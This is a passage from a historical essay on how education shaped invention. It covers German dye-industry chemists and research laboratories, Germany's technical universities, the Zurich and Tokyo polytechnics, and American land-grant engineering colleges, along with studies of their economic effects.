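These careers don't show how large the surplus of chemists was, but some figures from just after the period suggest that it could exist alongside a shortage. *Die I.G. Farbenindustrie* (Elliott, 1991) reports that in 1925 the seven firms merging into the chemical group I.G. Farben turned away at least 500 chemists. In the same year BASF had 50 openings for inorganic and physical chemists but found suitable candidates for only 33. It offered the other 17 posts to organic chemists, along with 25 that were meant for them, and 275 people applied. The industry's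 big successes now came from careful study of how reactions proceed, as in making ammonia, while the universities were still training chemists to synthesise new organic compounds.

### Professors and firms

In the early years dye firms left much of their research to universities. Chemists had little idea why one molecule was purple and another colourless, so they tried one reagent after another on aniline to see what happened. This took laboratory skill more than factory equipment, and most of the important discoveries came from university researchers.

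Firms got access to this work through former students and teachers. In 1869 Carl Graebe and Carl Liebermann worked out how to make alizarin, the dye in madder, and joined with Caro at BASF to patent the process in Britain. Perkin discovered a synthesis at the same time. Within a few years European farmers had to give up growing madder, and by 1886 the price of alizarin had fallen by about 97 percent. Hofmann advised AGFA after he moved to Berlin and seems to have held shares in it. Bayer had no central research laboratory when it hired Duisberg, so it first sent him to the University of Strasbourg for six months to work on problems that interested it.

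AGFA went furthest in relying on academic chemists for research. *The emergence of research laboratories in the dyestuffs industry, 1870–1900* (Homburg, 1992) reports that a professor in Bonn and several chemists in Berlin did research for the firm, and that between 1877 and 1883 the resulting patents were often in Martius's name. British firms also had academic advisers, but fewer leading organic chemists lived nearby. When Hoechst hired Eduard von Gerichten from the University of Erlangen in 1883, he had mixed feelings about going because the pay was much better, but he had learned as a student that great inventions came from universities, not chemical firms.

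### Research becomes a department

An industrial research laboratory is a department where a firm pays employees to invent. Several of the larger German dye companies set one up between 1877 and 1883, according to Homburg. By then Germany had held about half the world dye market for several years, so these laboratories cannot explain how it overtook Britain. University-trained chemists had worked in industry since the start of the century, but nearly always as managers, works chemists or analysts. Homburg criticises an earlier historian, John Beer, for calling the academic chemists whom BASF and Hoechst hired in the late 1860s a research staff. In the years when Germany caught up, trained chemists seem to have been useful mainly because they could reproduce foreign dyes and make them more cheaply.

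It is hard to say exactly when companies went from employing a chemist with a bench to having a research laboratory. A Paris trade directory listed a research laboratory in 1865, the earliest use of the term that Homburg knows of. In Britain, the Atlas Dye Works of Brooke, Simpson & Spiller employed a research chemist from about 1874, followed by two others in turn. Homburg thinks the decisive step was creating a hierarchy in which a head directed the research of several assistants. Caro got a new position of this kind at BASF in 1877, and Griess, who had stayed in Britain, wrote to Caro that he was very jealous.

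Two things had changed by then. In 1865 August Kekulé, a former student of Liebig, had proposed that the six carbon atoms of benzene form a ring. The idea took more than ten years to affect dye making, but by about 1880 chemists understood the structure of dyes well enough to search for new ones systematically. The other change was Germany's first national patent law, in 1877. Firms that had been able to live by copying now needed their own dyes, and people who could judge the patents that others filed or offered for sale. Pithan (2019), in *The Discursive Legitimation of New Ideas*, summarises Homburg's explanation as a combination of this law, the growing number of academic chemists and competition between firms.

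The patent law also created work for researchers. After lobbying by the dye industry, it allowed patents on chemical processes but not on the chemicals themselves, according to ICIS's *Germany beat the British to dominate dyes* (2008). A competitor could therefore sell the same dye if its chemists found another way to make it. Firms had to look for ways around their competitors' patents, and for ways around their own so that they could patent those first. They later filed so many patents that people spoke of "carpet patenting".

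By the 1890s the laboratories of Bayer, BASF and Hoechst were discovering the vast majority of new dyes. Hoechst had 25 works and laboratory chemists in 1880, and a BASF staff book lists 166 chemists who joined the Ludwigshafen works between 1865 and 1896, about five a year. The available staff figures do not separate researchers from other chemists. Bayer built a large new laboratory between 1889 and 1891, and the company dates its Main Scientific Laboratory to 1891 and its Patent Department to 1896 (Bayer, 2020). Georg Meyer-Thurow's *The Industrialization of Invention* (1982) studies Bayer, but Homburg thinks its account of how such laboratories arose has serious defects.

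### A chemist's working life

*The Chemical Industry on the Continent* (Baron, 1909) describes a Bayer research laboratory that looked much like a British university laboratory, with rows of benches and cupboards, except that each bench had its own supply of electricity, compressed air, steam, and hot and cold water. A new research chemist earned about £100 in his first year. If he proved useful, the company usually offered him a contract for several years, and he received a royalty on products made by processes he had invented.

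The industrial chemist also gave up some freedom. The large German dye works kept chemists strictly to their own departments so that nobody could learn enough to be valuable to a competitor, and their contracts made it difficult to leave early. As early as 1863–64, the dye firm Kalle employed a chemist whose contract barred him from the production rooms. Such restrictions must have made it harder for chemists to learn from one another, which Liebig's students had done all the time. Bayer made up for some of this with daily conferences, where the staff heard about new processes and inventions and discussed their value to the firm.

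Dye research was easy to divide. By 1914 manufacturers were selling about 900 synthetic dyes made from some 270 intermediate chemicals. A laboratory could presumably give each chemist a group of related compounds to combine and test, much as Liebig had divided up research on fats. But the research problems now came from the market. August Bernthsen, who worked in BASF's main laboratory, recalled that he had hoped to hear from the factory what the business needed, but the company told him to study competitors' patent applications instead.

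In *Contracting Invention*, Maestrejuam finds that chemical companies used employment contracts to "routinize" innovation and demanded the exclusive right to develop or shelve an employee's invention. This caused friction with many chemists, who wanted to choose their own research goals and had their own ideas about who owned their work.

It is uncertain whether the royalties made chemists more inventive. *Incentives and innovation*, a study of contracts in the German chemical and electrical industries around 1900, finds that researchers who had received larger bonuses later patented more, while those with a higher total income patented less. Good inventors would have earned larger bonuses anyway, so the first result may only reflect their ability. An earlier version of the study found no link between pay and inventive output.

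### Was education the cause?

Patent law is the most serious alternative to Murmann's explanation. Until 1877 Germany had no effective patent protection for dyes, so anyone who could copy a dye was free to sell it. In Britain, Perkin's patent gave him a monopoly and high profits. In France, the courts gave one company, La Fuchsine, a patent so broad that it could have the police close other dye makers. At least seven firms stopped production and moved to Switzerland, which had no patent law. France's market share was already falling in the mid-1860s, before Pelouze died, so patents probably started the decline there and the shortage of chemists made it harder to recover.

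Switzerland's success in dyes could be explained by either education or the freedom to copy. It did well without coal or a large textile industry, and it had excellent organic chemistry in Zurich and Geneva, with professors and students moving freely between its universities and Germany's. But it also had no patents, and it received the French exiles. The Netherlands is a little more informative. It abolished its patent law in 1869 and still did not become one of the five main dye producers, which suggests that freedom to copy was not enough. However, the country was small, and the German firms were already well established by then.

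Murmann (2003), in *Knowledge and Competitive Advantage*, ranks the universities first among the causes of Germany's early success and patent law second. He thinks the timing of the patent law was lucky. Free entry before it passed in 1877 produced many firms and forced them to become efficient. Fifteen-year patents on new processes then helped the survivors pay for research, just as chemistry had become systematic enough to make it worthwhile. If the law had come in 1858, he argues, fewer firms would have entered and more of the inefficient ones would have survived. His argument is plausible but rests on one industry in a handful of countries. Even the role of patents and research after 1877 needs better evidence. Cramer, in *Patent Law, Research, and Competitiveness*, calls the view that patents and laboratories full of trained chemists made the German firms innovative "broadly accepted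 but empirically unproven", and proposes to test it with company archives and patent statistics.

State funding had its effect largely through education. At the end of the nineteenth century the British government gave universities £26,000 a year, while Prussia alone gave its universities £476,000. By 1911–12 the figures were £123,000 and £700,000. These sums leave out private money, so they exaggerate the difference in what universities could spend.

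The dye industry helped bring about some of this spending. Henry Böttinger, a director of Bayer, sat in the Prussian parliament and was a close friend of Friedrich Althoff, the official who controlled appointments of professors in Prussia from 1882 to 1907. Duisberg drafted a petition for more chemistry professors, and the large dye firms helped pay for the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Chemistry in Berlin. So although the supply of chemists came first, by 1900 the industry's success was also a reason Germany trained so many. Murmann calls this coevolution, because firms and universities affected each other's growth. A simple comparison of chemists and market shares in 1914 would therefore overstate the effect of education.

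British complaints from the period are also weak evidence, because the people who linked education to the success of the chemical industry were largely academic chemists, who used the argument to promote their own research and teaching (Donnelly 1987).

A dye firm also had to sell what its chemists invented. Demand for any one colour was often too small to keep a production line busy, so the large firms made many dyes on the same equipment, which was profitable only if they had steady orders for all of them. Bayer built a large sales organisation, and by 1888 its shipping office served 10,000 customers. *Comparing evolutionary dynamics across different national settings* lists both the supply of skilled people and the savings from making more dyes, and more kinds of dye, among the likely reasons for Germany's lead.

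Murmann compares Bayer with Jäger, a dye firm from the same town, Barmen. Both had traded in natural dyes before they started making synthetic ones, Jäger in 1858 and Bayer in 1863. Bayer took large risks and nearly went bankrupt before a new alizarin plant saved it. It built close ties to leading chemists, handed control to professional managers and put its profits into research, production and marketing. Jäger could have hired from the same universities as Bayer, but it remained a small family business and had less than one percent of the German market in 1914.

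## What did Germany's technical universities contribute to invention?

German universities trained the chemists who invented for the dye firms, but they did not teach mechanical, civil or electrical engineering. Separate state schools taught those subjects. They began in the 1820s and 1830s as polytechnic or trade schools, and by 1900 they had become Technische Hochschulen, technical universities with research institutes and the right to award doctorates. Admirers in Britain credited them with much of Germany's industrial rise. Historians who have looked at where the graduates went are less sure, particularly about the years before 1870.

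### From trade school to technical university

German industry at first got its engineers much as Britain did, from craftsmen who rose through the workshop. State officials doubted this would be enough to catch up with Britain. Baden opened a polytechnic school at Karlsruhe in 1825, partly inspired by the École Polytechnique in Paris, and Saxony opened one at Dresden in 1828. König (2016), in *Education and Social Standing*, notes that every large or medium-sized German state set up technical schools in the same two decades, giving Germany an unusually large number.

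The Dresden school started with 625 thalers, about a tenth of the amount in earlier proposals. Over its first four years, the timetable contained 196 hours of workshop practice, 172 hours of exercises (more than half of them in drawing) and 75 hours of mathematics, physics, chemistry and other theoretical subjects. By 1848–49 the school was teaching about eleven times as many hours of technical and scientific subjects as in its first year, while workshop hours had not changed. At Karlsruhe, Ferdinand Redtenbacher, professor of mechanical engineering from 1841 to 1863, taught students to design machines from the laws of mechanics instead of workshop rules of thumb.

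Professors made engineering more theoretical partly to raise its status. Lawyers held the senior posts in the civil service, and educated Germans valued Latin and Greek above technical skill. McClelland (1982), in *Professionalization and higher education*, describes how newer professions such as engineering formed organisations to lobby for recognition and better schooling. The technical schools took mathematics and physics as their models because the universities respected those subjects. Between the 1860s and the 1890s the states renamed the schools Technische Hochschulen. Prussia created Berlin's in 1879 by merging a building academy with a trade academy.

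Before 1899, Germany's Technische Hochschulen (technical universities) could not award doctorates, and this became the main symbol of their lower rank. That year Wilhelm II, as King of Prussia, gave the Prussian ones the right to do so, despite the universities' objections. A candidate had to pass the engineering diploma examination and then write a dissertation. The degree had a German title, *Doktor-Ingenieur*, which distinguished it from the universities' Latin ones. Other German states soon followed. Lundgreen (1982), in *Differentiation in German Higher Education*, dates equality with the universities to 1900, while König thinks it was complete only around 1920.

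Enrolment did not rise steadily. *Students Attending Universities and Other Institutions of Higher Learning in Prussia (1869–1912)*, from German History in Documents and Images, gives these figures. Despite the title, they cover the whole Empire, and they include people who attended lectures without enrolling for a degree.

| Year | Technische Hochschulen | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| 1869 | 2,928 | 13,997 |
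| 1875 | 5,449 | 16,357 |
| 1885 | 2,549 | 26,928 |
| 1896 | 7,747 | 29,476 |
| 1902 | 13,151 | 35,857 |
| 1912 | 11,349 | 56,483 |

The number of students fell by more than half between 1875 and 1885, probably because the slump after the crash of 1873 had made engineering posts scarce. It then rose fivefold over the next seventeen years. In Prussia, student numbers grew faster than the teaching staff. Lundgreen's figures for the Prussian Technische Hochschulen work out at about six students per teacher in 1885 and eleven in 1913, compared with about fifteen at the universities by then.

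### Reuleaux against Riedler

Germans argued bitterly over how much theory an engineer needed, and for eight years the best-known advocate on each side taught in the same department in Berlin.

Franz Reuleaux, a pupil of Redtenbacher, published a general theory of machines in 1875. He treated a machine as a chain of rigid parts in which each part allows its neighbour only certain movements, as a hinge allows only turning and a groove only sliding. If an engineer holds one part still, the others can move in only one way and the chain becomes a mechanism. Holding a different part still produces a different mechanism. In an ordinary steam engine, the frame and its cylinder are fixed, and the piston slides back and forth, turning a crank through a connecting rod. If the connecting rod is fixed instead, the same four parts become an engine whose cylinder rocks from side to side. Reuleaux devised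 symbols for the parts and their connections, and he hoped that engineers would use them to derive new mechanisms systematically instead of waiting for someone to think of them.

This would have been a literal method of invention, but the theory covers only motion. A designer can't use it to work out whether a shaft will break, how much coal an engine will burn or what the engine will cost to make, and the answers usually determine whether a new machine is any good.

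Alois Riedler, an Austrian who came to Berlin in 1888, thought professors had made engineering too abstract in order to impress the universities. He wanted students to practise design as industry did it, considering strength, heat, manufacture and cost together. After visiting American engineering schools in 1893, he pressed for machine laboratories, where students could run a full-sized steam engine, measure the steam it used and the power it delivered, and compare the results with their calculations. Munich had opened a small one in the 1870s, but most were built in the 1890s or later. Lundgreen counts four institutes for machine building at the Technische Hochschulen in 1895, eight in 1900 and sixteen in 1910. His source is a 1931 handbook, so he may have missed institutes that had closed by then.

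The laboratories changed engineering as a discipline as well as how it was taught. Professors still used physics and mathematics, but they took what they needed and tested it on the kinds of machines factories used. The Technische Hochschulen also began to hire more professors with industrial experience.

A paper in the programme of iCHSTM (2013), a congress on the history of science, technology and medicine, argues that Riedler was trying to join theory and practice in a new way because he worried about specialisation. Historians usually present him as the champion of practice, but he was also one of the main campaigners for the engineering doctorate, which suggests that he didn't simply dislike academic engineering.

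Both men tried to profit from new technology. Reuleaux obtained patents, invested in firms and promoted the Mannesmann brothers' process for rolling seamless steel tubes, but he lost nearly all his capital. Riedler ran a private engineering office alongside his professorship and became a millionaire, largely through his fast-running pumps. In 1908 the Prussian parliament spent two sittings on a dispute about him, partly over whether a professor should run such a business. Two careers are too few to show which approach was better for invention, and König thinks the compromises professors later reached did not settle the question either. More theoretical knowledge is easier to apply to new cases but harder to use in any particular one.

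### Where the graduates went

German governments in the 1820s and 1830s hoped that graduates would start factories or improve existing ones. König argues that the early technical schools, with a few exceptions, contributed little to industrialisation. Most former students entered public service, where they built roads, railways, canals and harbours, and manufacturers kept promoting their own craftsmen.

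Dresden seems to have been one of the exceptions. A volume for its twenty-fifth anniversary lists the careers of former students up to 1853. Of the 246 people listed, a third (82) were working as engineers, in a broad sense that includes mechanics and machine builders. Others owned or managed factories, and many taught mechanics or science at technical schools. More had gone into industry than into farming, services or public employment. But 246 people in twenty-five years is only about ten a year, too few to supply a region as industrial as Saxony, and some of them left. Among former students of the practical mechanical course, all of whom came from Saxony, 39 percent were working there in 1853 and about 30 percent elsewhere, including 18 percent outside the German-speaking lands.

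Some of the more flattering accounts of the early schools may come from the schools' later defenders. *The Teaching of Chemistry at the German Polytechnic Schools, 1803-1860* finds that the two standard histories, by Franz Schnabel and Karl-Heinz Manegold, fit poorly with documents from the first half of the nineteenth century. It argues that both historians were strongly influenced by the rhetoric of late-nineteenth-century spokesmen for the Technische Hochschulen, who were campaigning for equal rights.

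The case that the schools contributed to invention is stronger after 1870. Men trained in the workshop dominated German engineering until the 1880s, and then their share fell quickly. Most graduates of the Technische Hochschulen started in industry as designers. König believes that this emphasis on design helped German machine builders, who tended to make single machines and small series to customers' wishes, while American firms relied more on production engineers. Much of this design work was probably inventive but never patented.

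Some graduates made major inventions. Rudolf Diesel studied in Munich under Carl von Linde, whose lectures on heat taught him that steam engines turned little of the energy in coal into work. He patented his engine in 1892 and spent years developing it with a machine works in Augsburg. He got the idea from theory, but he needed the works' money, equipment and skilled mechanics to build an engine that ran.

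Most school-trained engineers never attended a Technische Hochschule. As the courses there became more theoretical, industrialists complained that the graduates did not suit their needs. Private founders, cities and manufacturers set up intermediate technical schools with shorter, more practical courses, and the German states later did the same. König estimates that Germany had more than 100,000 engineers before the First World War, and that those from the intermediate schools outnumbered those from the Technische Hochschulen by about five to one. Historians can only estimate these numbers because people at the time disagreed about who counted as an engineer.

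After 1900 a group of academic engineers, including Riedler, tried to reserve the title "engineer" for themselves and call engineers without academic training "technicians". They failed because industrialists valued practical experience and refused to lower the standing of people they depended on. Companies apparently saw little difference between the two groups. *Engineers in Germany*, a history of the profession up to 1933, has a section on firms' equal treatment of graduates from technical universities and other technical schools.

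In *New Profession, Old Order*, Gispen (1990) describes a crowded and divided profession in which many graduates had poor positions and engineers never gained the prestige or power that their technical achievements seemed to deserve. Yet he thinks the variety of schools and routes into engineering was probably the best condition for rapid technological progress. This is plausible, since a firm could hire a mathematically trained designer, a more practically trained engineer from an intermediate school and a former fitter, and have all three work on the same machine. Graduates' disappointing careers are weak evidence against the schools, because an oversupply of engineers lowers their pay but gives firms more people to choose from, as the surplus of chemists had done in the dye industry.

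Inkster (2004) finds in *Engineers as Patentees and the Cultures of Invention 1830-1914 and Beyond* that British engineers managed without technical universities like Germany's until the 1880s. Inventors could learn through apprenticeships and from partners, evening lectures and technical publications. The Patent Office library in London recorded 493,000 readers between 1855 and 1882. Inkster thinks these sources met inventors' needs better than a formal system could have, though this is harder to show.

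### Electrical engineering

Electrical engineering should offer the strongest evidence that the technical universities (Technische Hochschulen) contributed to invention, because Germany became a leader in the field and the technology rested on physics. Lotysz argues in *The German 'academic' style of expertise* that combining academic training with laboratory research led to science-based industries, especially chemicals and electrical engineering, but also widened the gap between theory and practice.

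Germany's technical universities probably did not drive early electrical invention, because their chairs in the subject came later. Werner Siemens founded his telegraph company in 1847 and described his dynamo, a machine for generating strong currents, in 1867. The first German chair of electrical engineering dates from 1882, at Darmstadt, and Aachen opened an institute in 1883. Schools created these posts because firms were starting to build generators, lighting and motors. Telegraphy, though older, had led to hardly any such posts. The subject later moved away from physics and closer to mechanical engineering before it became independent.

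In earlier work on the electrical industry before 1914, König distinguished several meanings of "science-based industry": graduates bring knowledge into firms, firms take research results directly from universities, scientific discoveries later lead to products, or firms' own research departments develop new technology. He concluded that electrical engineering was at least as much an industry-based science as a science-based industry, because firms solved many of the problems first and professors then organized, explained and taught the solutions.

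Teaching at Germany's technical universities could produce inventors. Mikhail Dolivo-Dobrovolsky, a Russian, studied at Darmstadt and became an assistant to its professor of electrical engineering, Erasmus Kittler. In 1887 he joined the Berlin electrical company AEG, where he developed a practical three-phase motor within a few years. Students could learn in a few terms what the first electrical engineers had worked out over decades, then build on it. Graduates may therefore have mattered a great deal to the electrical industry even if their professors' research did not.

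### Which skills went with patents?

Cinnirella and Streb (2017), in *The Role of Human Capital and Innovation in Economic Development*, compared schooling, craft skill and patents across the counties of Prussia. They used renewals to separate valuable patents from trivial ones, as Hanlon had for Britain. The owner of a German patent had to pay a yearly fee that rose from 50 marks to 700 over fifteen years. Owners gave up 70 percent of patents within five years and kept about 5 percent for the full term. Cinnirella and Streb counted a patent as valuable if its owner kept it for at least ten years. They found 1,740 such patents granted in Prussia between 1877 and 1890. Berlin had 464 of them, and 65 percent of counties had none.

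They then asked whether counties with more of a given skill also had more valuable patents, measuring skills by the literacy rate in 1871, enrolment in secondary schools, and the share of master craftsmen in the population in 1849. They excluded Berlin and controlled for population, urbanisation, religion, large estates and migration.

Literacy and master craftsmen were both associated with more patents, but of different kinds. Counties with many master craftsmen had a larger number of valuable patents held by independent inventors, and more patents in metalworking, machine parts and steam boilers. Counties with high literacy had more patents held by firms, and more in chemicals and electrical engineering. Secondary schooling was not associated with more patents overall, and in many estimates it was associated with fewer patents by firms. Most secondary pupils attended the *Gymnasium*, which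 gave sixteen of its thirty weekly hours to Latin and Greek and only one or two to physics or natural history.

Surprisingly, ordinary literacy seemed to matter most in the industries closest to science. Cinnirella and Streb suggest that people who could read learned about ideas from elsewhere, or that high literacy was a sign of healthier and better-educated children generally. Advanced firms also needed many literate employees. At BASF, the number of chemists, clerks and technicians grew tenfold between 1876 and 1900. But the firms may have chosen to settle in well-educated counties, or their taxes may have paid for the schools, and Cinnirella and Streb can't distinguish between these possibilities. The result for craftsmen has a similar weakness, because master craftsmen were most common in old industrial regions such as Silesia and the Ruhr, which had other advantages.

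The study supports the sceptics on one point, that craft skill was still closely linked to mechanical invention in the 1880s, half a century after the polytechnic schools opened. But it offers little direct evidence about the Technische Hochschulen, because it does not measure how many of their graduates lived in each county. Large firms recruited researchers from all over the country, so a school's effect could show up hundreds of kilometres away. German patents also named the holder and not the inventor, so they omit employees who did the work. The study period, 1877 to 1890, covers the years when enrolment had collapsed and ends before machine laboratories and the engineering doctorate were introduced. *Multimodal LLMs for Historical Dataset Construction from Archival Image Scans* (2025) presents a dataset of German patents that runs to 1918, which could help historians study the later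 years.

### Zurich and Tokyo

Lotysz notes that many countries, including Japan and the United States, adopted the German model with changes. One of the earliest versions was the polytechnic that the Swiss federal government opened in Zurich in 1855. It took much of its plan from Karlsruhe and many of its professors from Germany, including Reuleaux, who taught in Zurich before he moved to Berlin. But Switzerland put engineering, mathematics, the natural sciences and some humanities into one national school, whereas each German state ran its own technical school and kept engineering apart from the university. The Zurich polytechnic gained the right to award doctorates about ten years after the Prussian schools did. Until then, its graduates could submit a dissertation to the University of Zurich, as Albert Einstein did in 1905.

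Tokyo's Imperial College of Engineering, which opened in 1873, combined several models. Its first principal, Henry Dyer, was a Scottish engineer of about 25 who had served an apprenticeship and then studied at the University of Glasgow. He admired the scientific teaching of the continental schools, but he also wanted his students to learn in the workshop as British engineers did. They spent two years on general and scientific subjects, two on their branch of engineering and two mainly on practical work. Dyer could require both kinds of training from the start because Japan had no engineering profession that distrusted schools and no old universities that looked down on engineers. In 1886 the government merged the college into the Imperial University in Tokyo, which gave its engineers university rank thirteen years before Prussian engineers could earn a doctorate.

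The Ministry of Public Works ran the college, and students it funded had to work for the government for seven years afterwards. The college therefore trained people largely for the state, as the early German polytechnics had. Jōkichi Takamine, who graduated in chemistry in its first class in 1879, began his career as an official. He later moved to the United States, where he patented a starch-digesting enzyme preparation in 1894 and isolated adrenaline a few years later.

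## How did American colleges produce engineers in quantity?

The United States copied the German doctorate, but it trained most of its engineers in four-year colleges, many of them funded partly by proceeds from federal land. Very few colleges trained engineers before the Civil War. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in Troy, New York, opened in 1824 and later specialised in civil engineering. The army's academy at West Point trained men who also built canals and railways, and Harvard and Yale opened scientific schools in 1847. Charles Mann, who surveyed the field in *A Study of Engineering Education* (1918), could hardly find one mechanical engineer with specialised schooling among the many who built the country's locomotives, machine tools and farm machinery between 1820 and 1870. American machine builders, like British ones, had learned in the workshop.

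### Turning land into colleges

Justin Morrill of Vermont sponsored the first Morrill Act, which became law in July 1862, after the Southern members who had opposed it had left Congress. The act gave each state 30,000 acres of federal land for every senator and representative (National Archives, *Morrill Act (1862)*). States with enough public land chose their acres at home. The others received scrip, certificates that a buyer could exchange for public land, mostly in the West. These states had to sell their scrip because a state could not use it to claim land inside another state.

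New York received 990,000 acres for its 33 members of Congress and used the proceeds to endow Cornell University, according to HeinOnline's *This Land Is Your Land Grant University* (2026). Pennsylvania had 26 members and received 780,000 acres, according to the Centre County Historical Society's *Morrill Land-Grant College Act*. The state had to invest the money in safe securities that paid at least 5 percent, and the interest supported the college. At the government's usual price of $1.25 an acre, Pennsylvania's share would have raised $975,000, which would have earned $48,750 a year at 5 percent. Scrip often sold for much less because many states were selling at once, and many states squandered the revenue, according to the National Archives. More than 10 million of the acres granted under the act came from Native American tribes, which often signed treaties under threat of violence.

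The colleges had to teach agriculture, military tactics and "the mechanic arts", which came to mean engineering. They could also teach other sciences and the classics, and the Act left the details to the state legislatures. A state could spend up to a tenth of the money on land for a site or an experimental farm, but it had to pay for buildings itself. A state that didn't open a college within five years lost the grant. Each college had to report on its experiments every year and mail a copy to all the others.

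A second Morrill Act in 1890 gave money instead of land. It targeted the former Confederate states, which could receive the money only if they admitted students regardless of race or ran separate colleges for Black students. Most of them chose separate colleges.

### Many schools, few students

State legislatures took the land eagerly. Mann counts four engineering schools in 1860, 17 in 1870 and 85 in 1880, while the National Academies' *Evolution of American Engineering* gives six in 1862 and 70 in 1872. But few students came. In 1870 the schools together had about 1,400 students, or roughly 80 each, and graduated only about 100. Mann's approximate totals of engineering degrees show how long the schools took to fill.

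| Period | Engineering degrees | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1871 | 866 | |
| 1871–1880 | 2,259 | 226 |
| 1881–1890 | 3,837 | 384 |
| 1891–1900 | 10,430 | 1,043 |
| 1901–1910 | 21,000 | 2,100 |
| 1911–1915 | 17,000 | 3,400 |

In the 1870s the average school produced about three or four engineers a year. At many schools, up to nine in ten students left before finishing. The historian Eldon Johnson argued in 1981 that reformers had created the land-grant colleges to serve an ideal, without demand from farmers or manufacturers. Nobody was sure what the colleges should teach, and their finances were precarious. In Ohio, the opening of the land-grant college left an older public university so short of students that it closed its college department for about twelve years.

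Between 1870 and 1916, the number of engineering graduates per million Americans rose from about 3 a year to 43. Growth sped up after 1890, when the schools had been open for twenty years and large electrical, steel and machinery companies were hiring. The schools also kept more of their students, although about 60 percent still failed to graduate in Mann's day. The colleges seem to have reached people who would not otherwise have had a higher education. In a 1924 survey that MIT OpenCourseWare summarises, only 13 percent of engineers' fathers had a college degree, and nine in ten freshmen had needed to work for a year before starting college.

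The Morrill Act was only partly responsible for the number of engineers American colleges produced. Around 1917, only 46 of the country's 126 engineering colleges were land-grant colleges, though they were among the larger ones. One estimate is that land-grant colleges produced 76 percent of new mechanical engineers and 63 percent of new civil and electrical engineers in 1900.

Most American engineers in 1880 and 1900 still had no engineering degree. The country had about 7,000 engineers in 1880, but its schools had only ever awarded about 3,100 engineering degrees. By 1900 it had 45,000 engineers, and its schools had awarded about 17,400 degrees in total. Even if every graduate had still been alive and working as an engineer, graduates would have made up less than half the profession in both years.

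By Mann's figures, the eleven German Technische Hochschulen were graduating about 1,800 engineers a year in 1911. American schools produced nearly twice as many, or about 30 percent more per capita. But the German figure leaves out the intermediate schools, which some of the American graduates would probably have attended had they studied in Germany.

### The experiment stations

Most early land-grant colleges did little research. The Hatch Act of 1887 changed this for agriculture by giving each state $15,000 a year for an experiment station, normally attached to its land-grant college. The idea came from Germany. Samuel Johnson, who had studied chemistry in Leipzig and Munich, campaigned for such stations for years before Connecticut opened the first state station in 1875.

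Station scientists analysed fertilisers, compared crop varieties and feeds, and published bulletins for farmers. In 1890 Stephen Babcock of the Wisconsin station invented a simple test for the fat in milk. A dairy worker added sulphuric acid to a sample, spun it in a centrifuge and read the fat content off the neck of the bottle. Dairies could then pay farmers for the fat they delivered, which gave farmers less reason to water the milk. But much of the stations' early work was routine testing, and in 1906 Congress gave them additional money that they could spend only on original research.

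Rosenberg and Steinmueller (2023) cite agriculture, aviation and chemicals as fields in which American universities both added to knowledge and found new ways to spread it. Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley found that agricultural experiment stations raised the productivity of nearby farms, but that the advantage faded after about twenty years. The stations may have become less useful, or their results may have spread to farms elsewhere.

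Congress never financed engineering research in the same way. Illinois and Iowa opened engineering experiment stations with state money in 1903 and 1904, but most engineering professors who wanted to do research had to find a firm to pay for it.

### Did the colleges make their regions richer?

Graduates could move anywhere, so it is hard to tell how much a college did for the area around it. *Engineering Growth* (Valencia Caicedo and Maloney, 2020) used the 1880 census to count the people who gave their occupation as engineer in 1,904 American counties. It divided each count by an estimate of the county's male workers and compared the result with household income in 2000. Counties with a higher share of engineers in 1880 were richer in 2000, even compared with counties in the same state that had similar geography, manufacturing, railways, literacy and numbers of lawyers and physicians.

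Something else might have attracted engineers to a county and also made it rich later. Valencia Caicedo and Maloney therefore used distance to the nearest 1862 land-grant college as an instrument. They predicted each county's number of engineers in 1880 from this distance, then tested whether counties with more predicted engineers had higher incomes in 2000. The prediction leaves out engineers who came because of a local boom, as long as the colleges' locations were unrelated to such booms. The estimated effect was 0.11, slightly larger than the 0.09 from the simple comparison.

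Valencia Caicedo and Maloney interpret this as about 10 percent higher income today for each additional standard deviation of engineers (a measure of how much counties typically differ), but their tables imply only about 2.4 percent. The tables also measure income in standard deviations, so the estimate of 0.11 means 11 percent of a standard deviation of income, and that standard deviation was roughly 22 percent. In the published version, Maloney and Valencia Caicedo (2022) write instead that differences in engineering density "accounted for 10% of the higher US county incomes today".

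The method assumes that distance to a college affected income in 2000 only through the number of engineers in 1880, and that states had not put colleges in places that were going to prosper anyway. Several checks support the second assumption. Being near a future college was not associated with more manufacturing in 1850 or 1860, and being near an existing one was not associated with more lawyers or physicians in 1880.

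The colleges of 1890 provide a placebo test because they did not exist in 1880 and so cannot have trained any engineers counted in that year's census. If states tended to put land-grant colleges where engineers already were, counties near the 1890 colleges should have had more engineers in 1880. Valencia Caicedo and Maloney found no significant link. The test is weaker than it looks, because many of the 1890 colleges served Black students in the segregated South, and legislatures presumably chose those sites for different reasons. The estimate for the 1890 colleges is also nearly half as large as the one for the 1862 colleges, and both are imprecise, so the data don't clearly show that the two differ.

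The first assumption is harder to defend, since a land-grant college does much more than train engineers. It also trains teachers and managers, employs people and attracts graduates, and still did so in 2000. Dropping the counties that contained a college hardly changed the result, but people in neighboring counties could also study or work at the college. The experiment stations may also have raised incomes by helping nearby farmers. But the link between engineers and income was concentrated in the less agricultural counties. It also shrank only a little when Valencia Caicedo and Maloney controlled for the number of engineers in each county today.

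Timing is also a problem. Most engineers in 1880 had no degree, some of the graduates came from old schools such as Rensselaer, and many land-grant colleges had barely started, so it is hard to see how the land-grant colleges could already have had much effect on where engineers lived. Distance to a college may partly measure some other advantage of the place, and it is not a strong predictor of engineers. Economists like an instrument to score above 10 on the usual test of strength. Distance scores 13.8, but 7.6 when the calculation allows for similarities between counties in the same state. A comparison that Michael Andrews devised, using the 202 counties that had been candidates for a college, gives results in the same direction, but they are very imprecise.

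Even if the estimate is right, patents accounted for only about 15 percent of the link between engineers and income, though counties with more engineers did have more patents. Valencia Caicedo and Maloney think engineers mattered more for adopting technology than for inventing it. In 1930, for example, factories used more horsepower in counties that had had more engineers in 1880. In Birmingham, Alabama, Northern steelmaking methods didn't suit the local ore, which was low in iron and high in phosphorus, and the South had too few engineers to adapt them.

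### MIT and the new kinds of engineering

The Library of Congress' *Morrill Act* also lists the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a private school in Boston and later Cambridge, among the colleges that the land grants helped to fund. Massachusetts gave MIT three-tenths of the state's grant and the rest to an agricultural college at Amherst. MIT's founder, William Barton Rogers, had taught apprentices in Baltimore in 1827. In an 1861 pamphlet, he argued that industrial workers needed systematic training in applied science to compete with other nations, and he proposed a department for industrial research. The school opened in 1865 with six courses of study, including civil engineering and architecture, and had fifteen by 1917.

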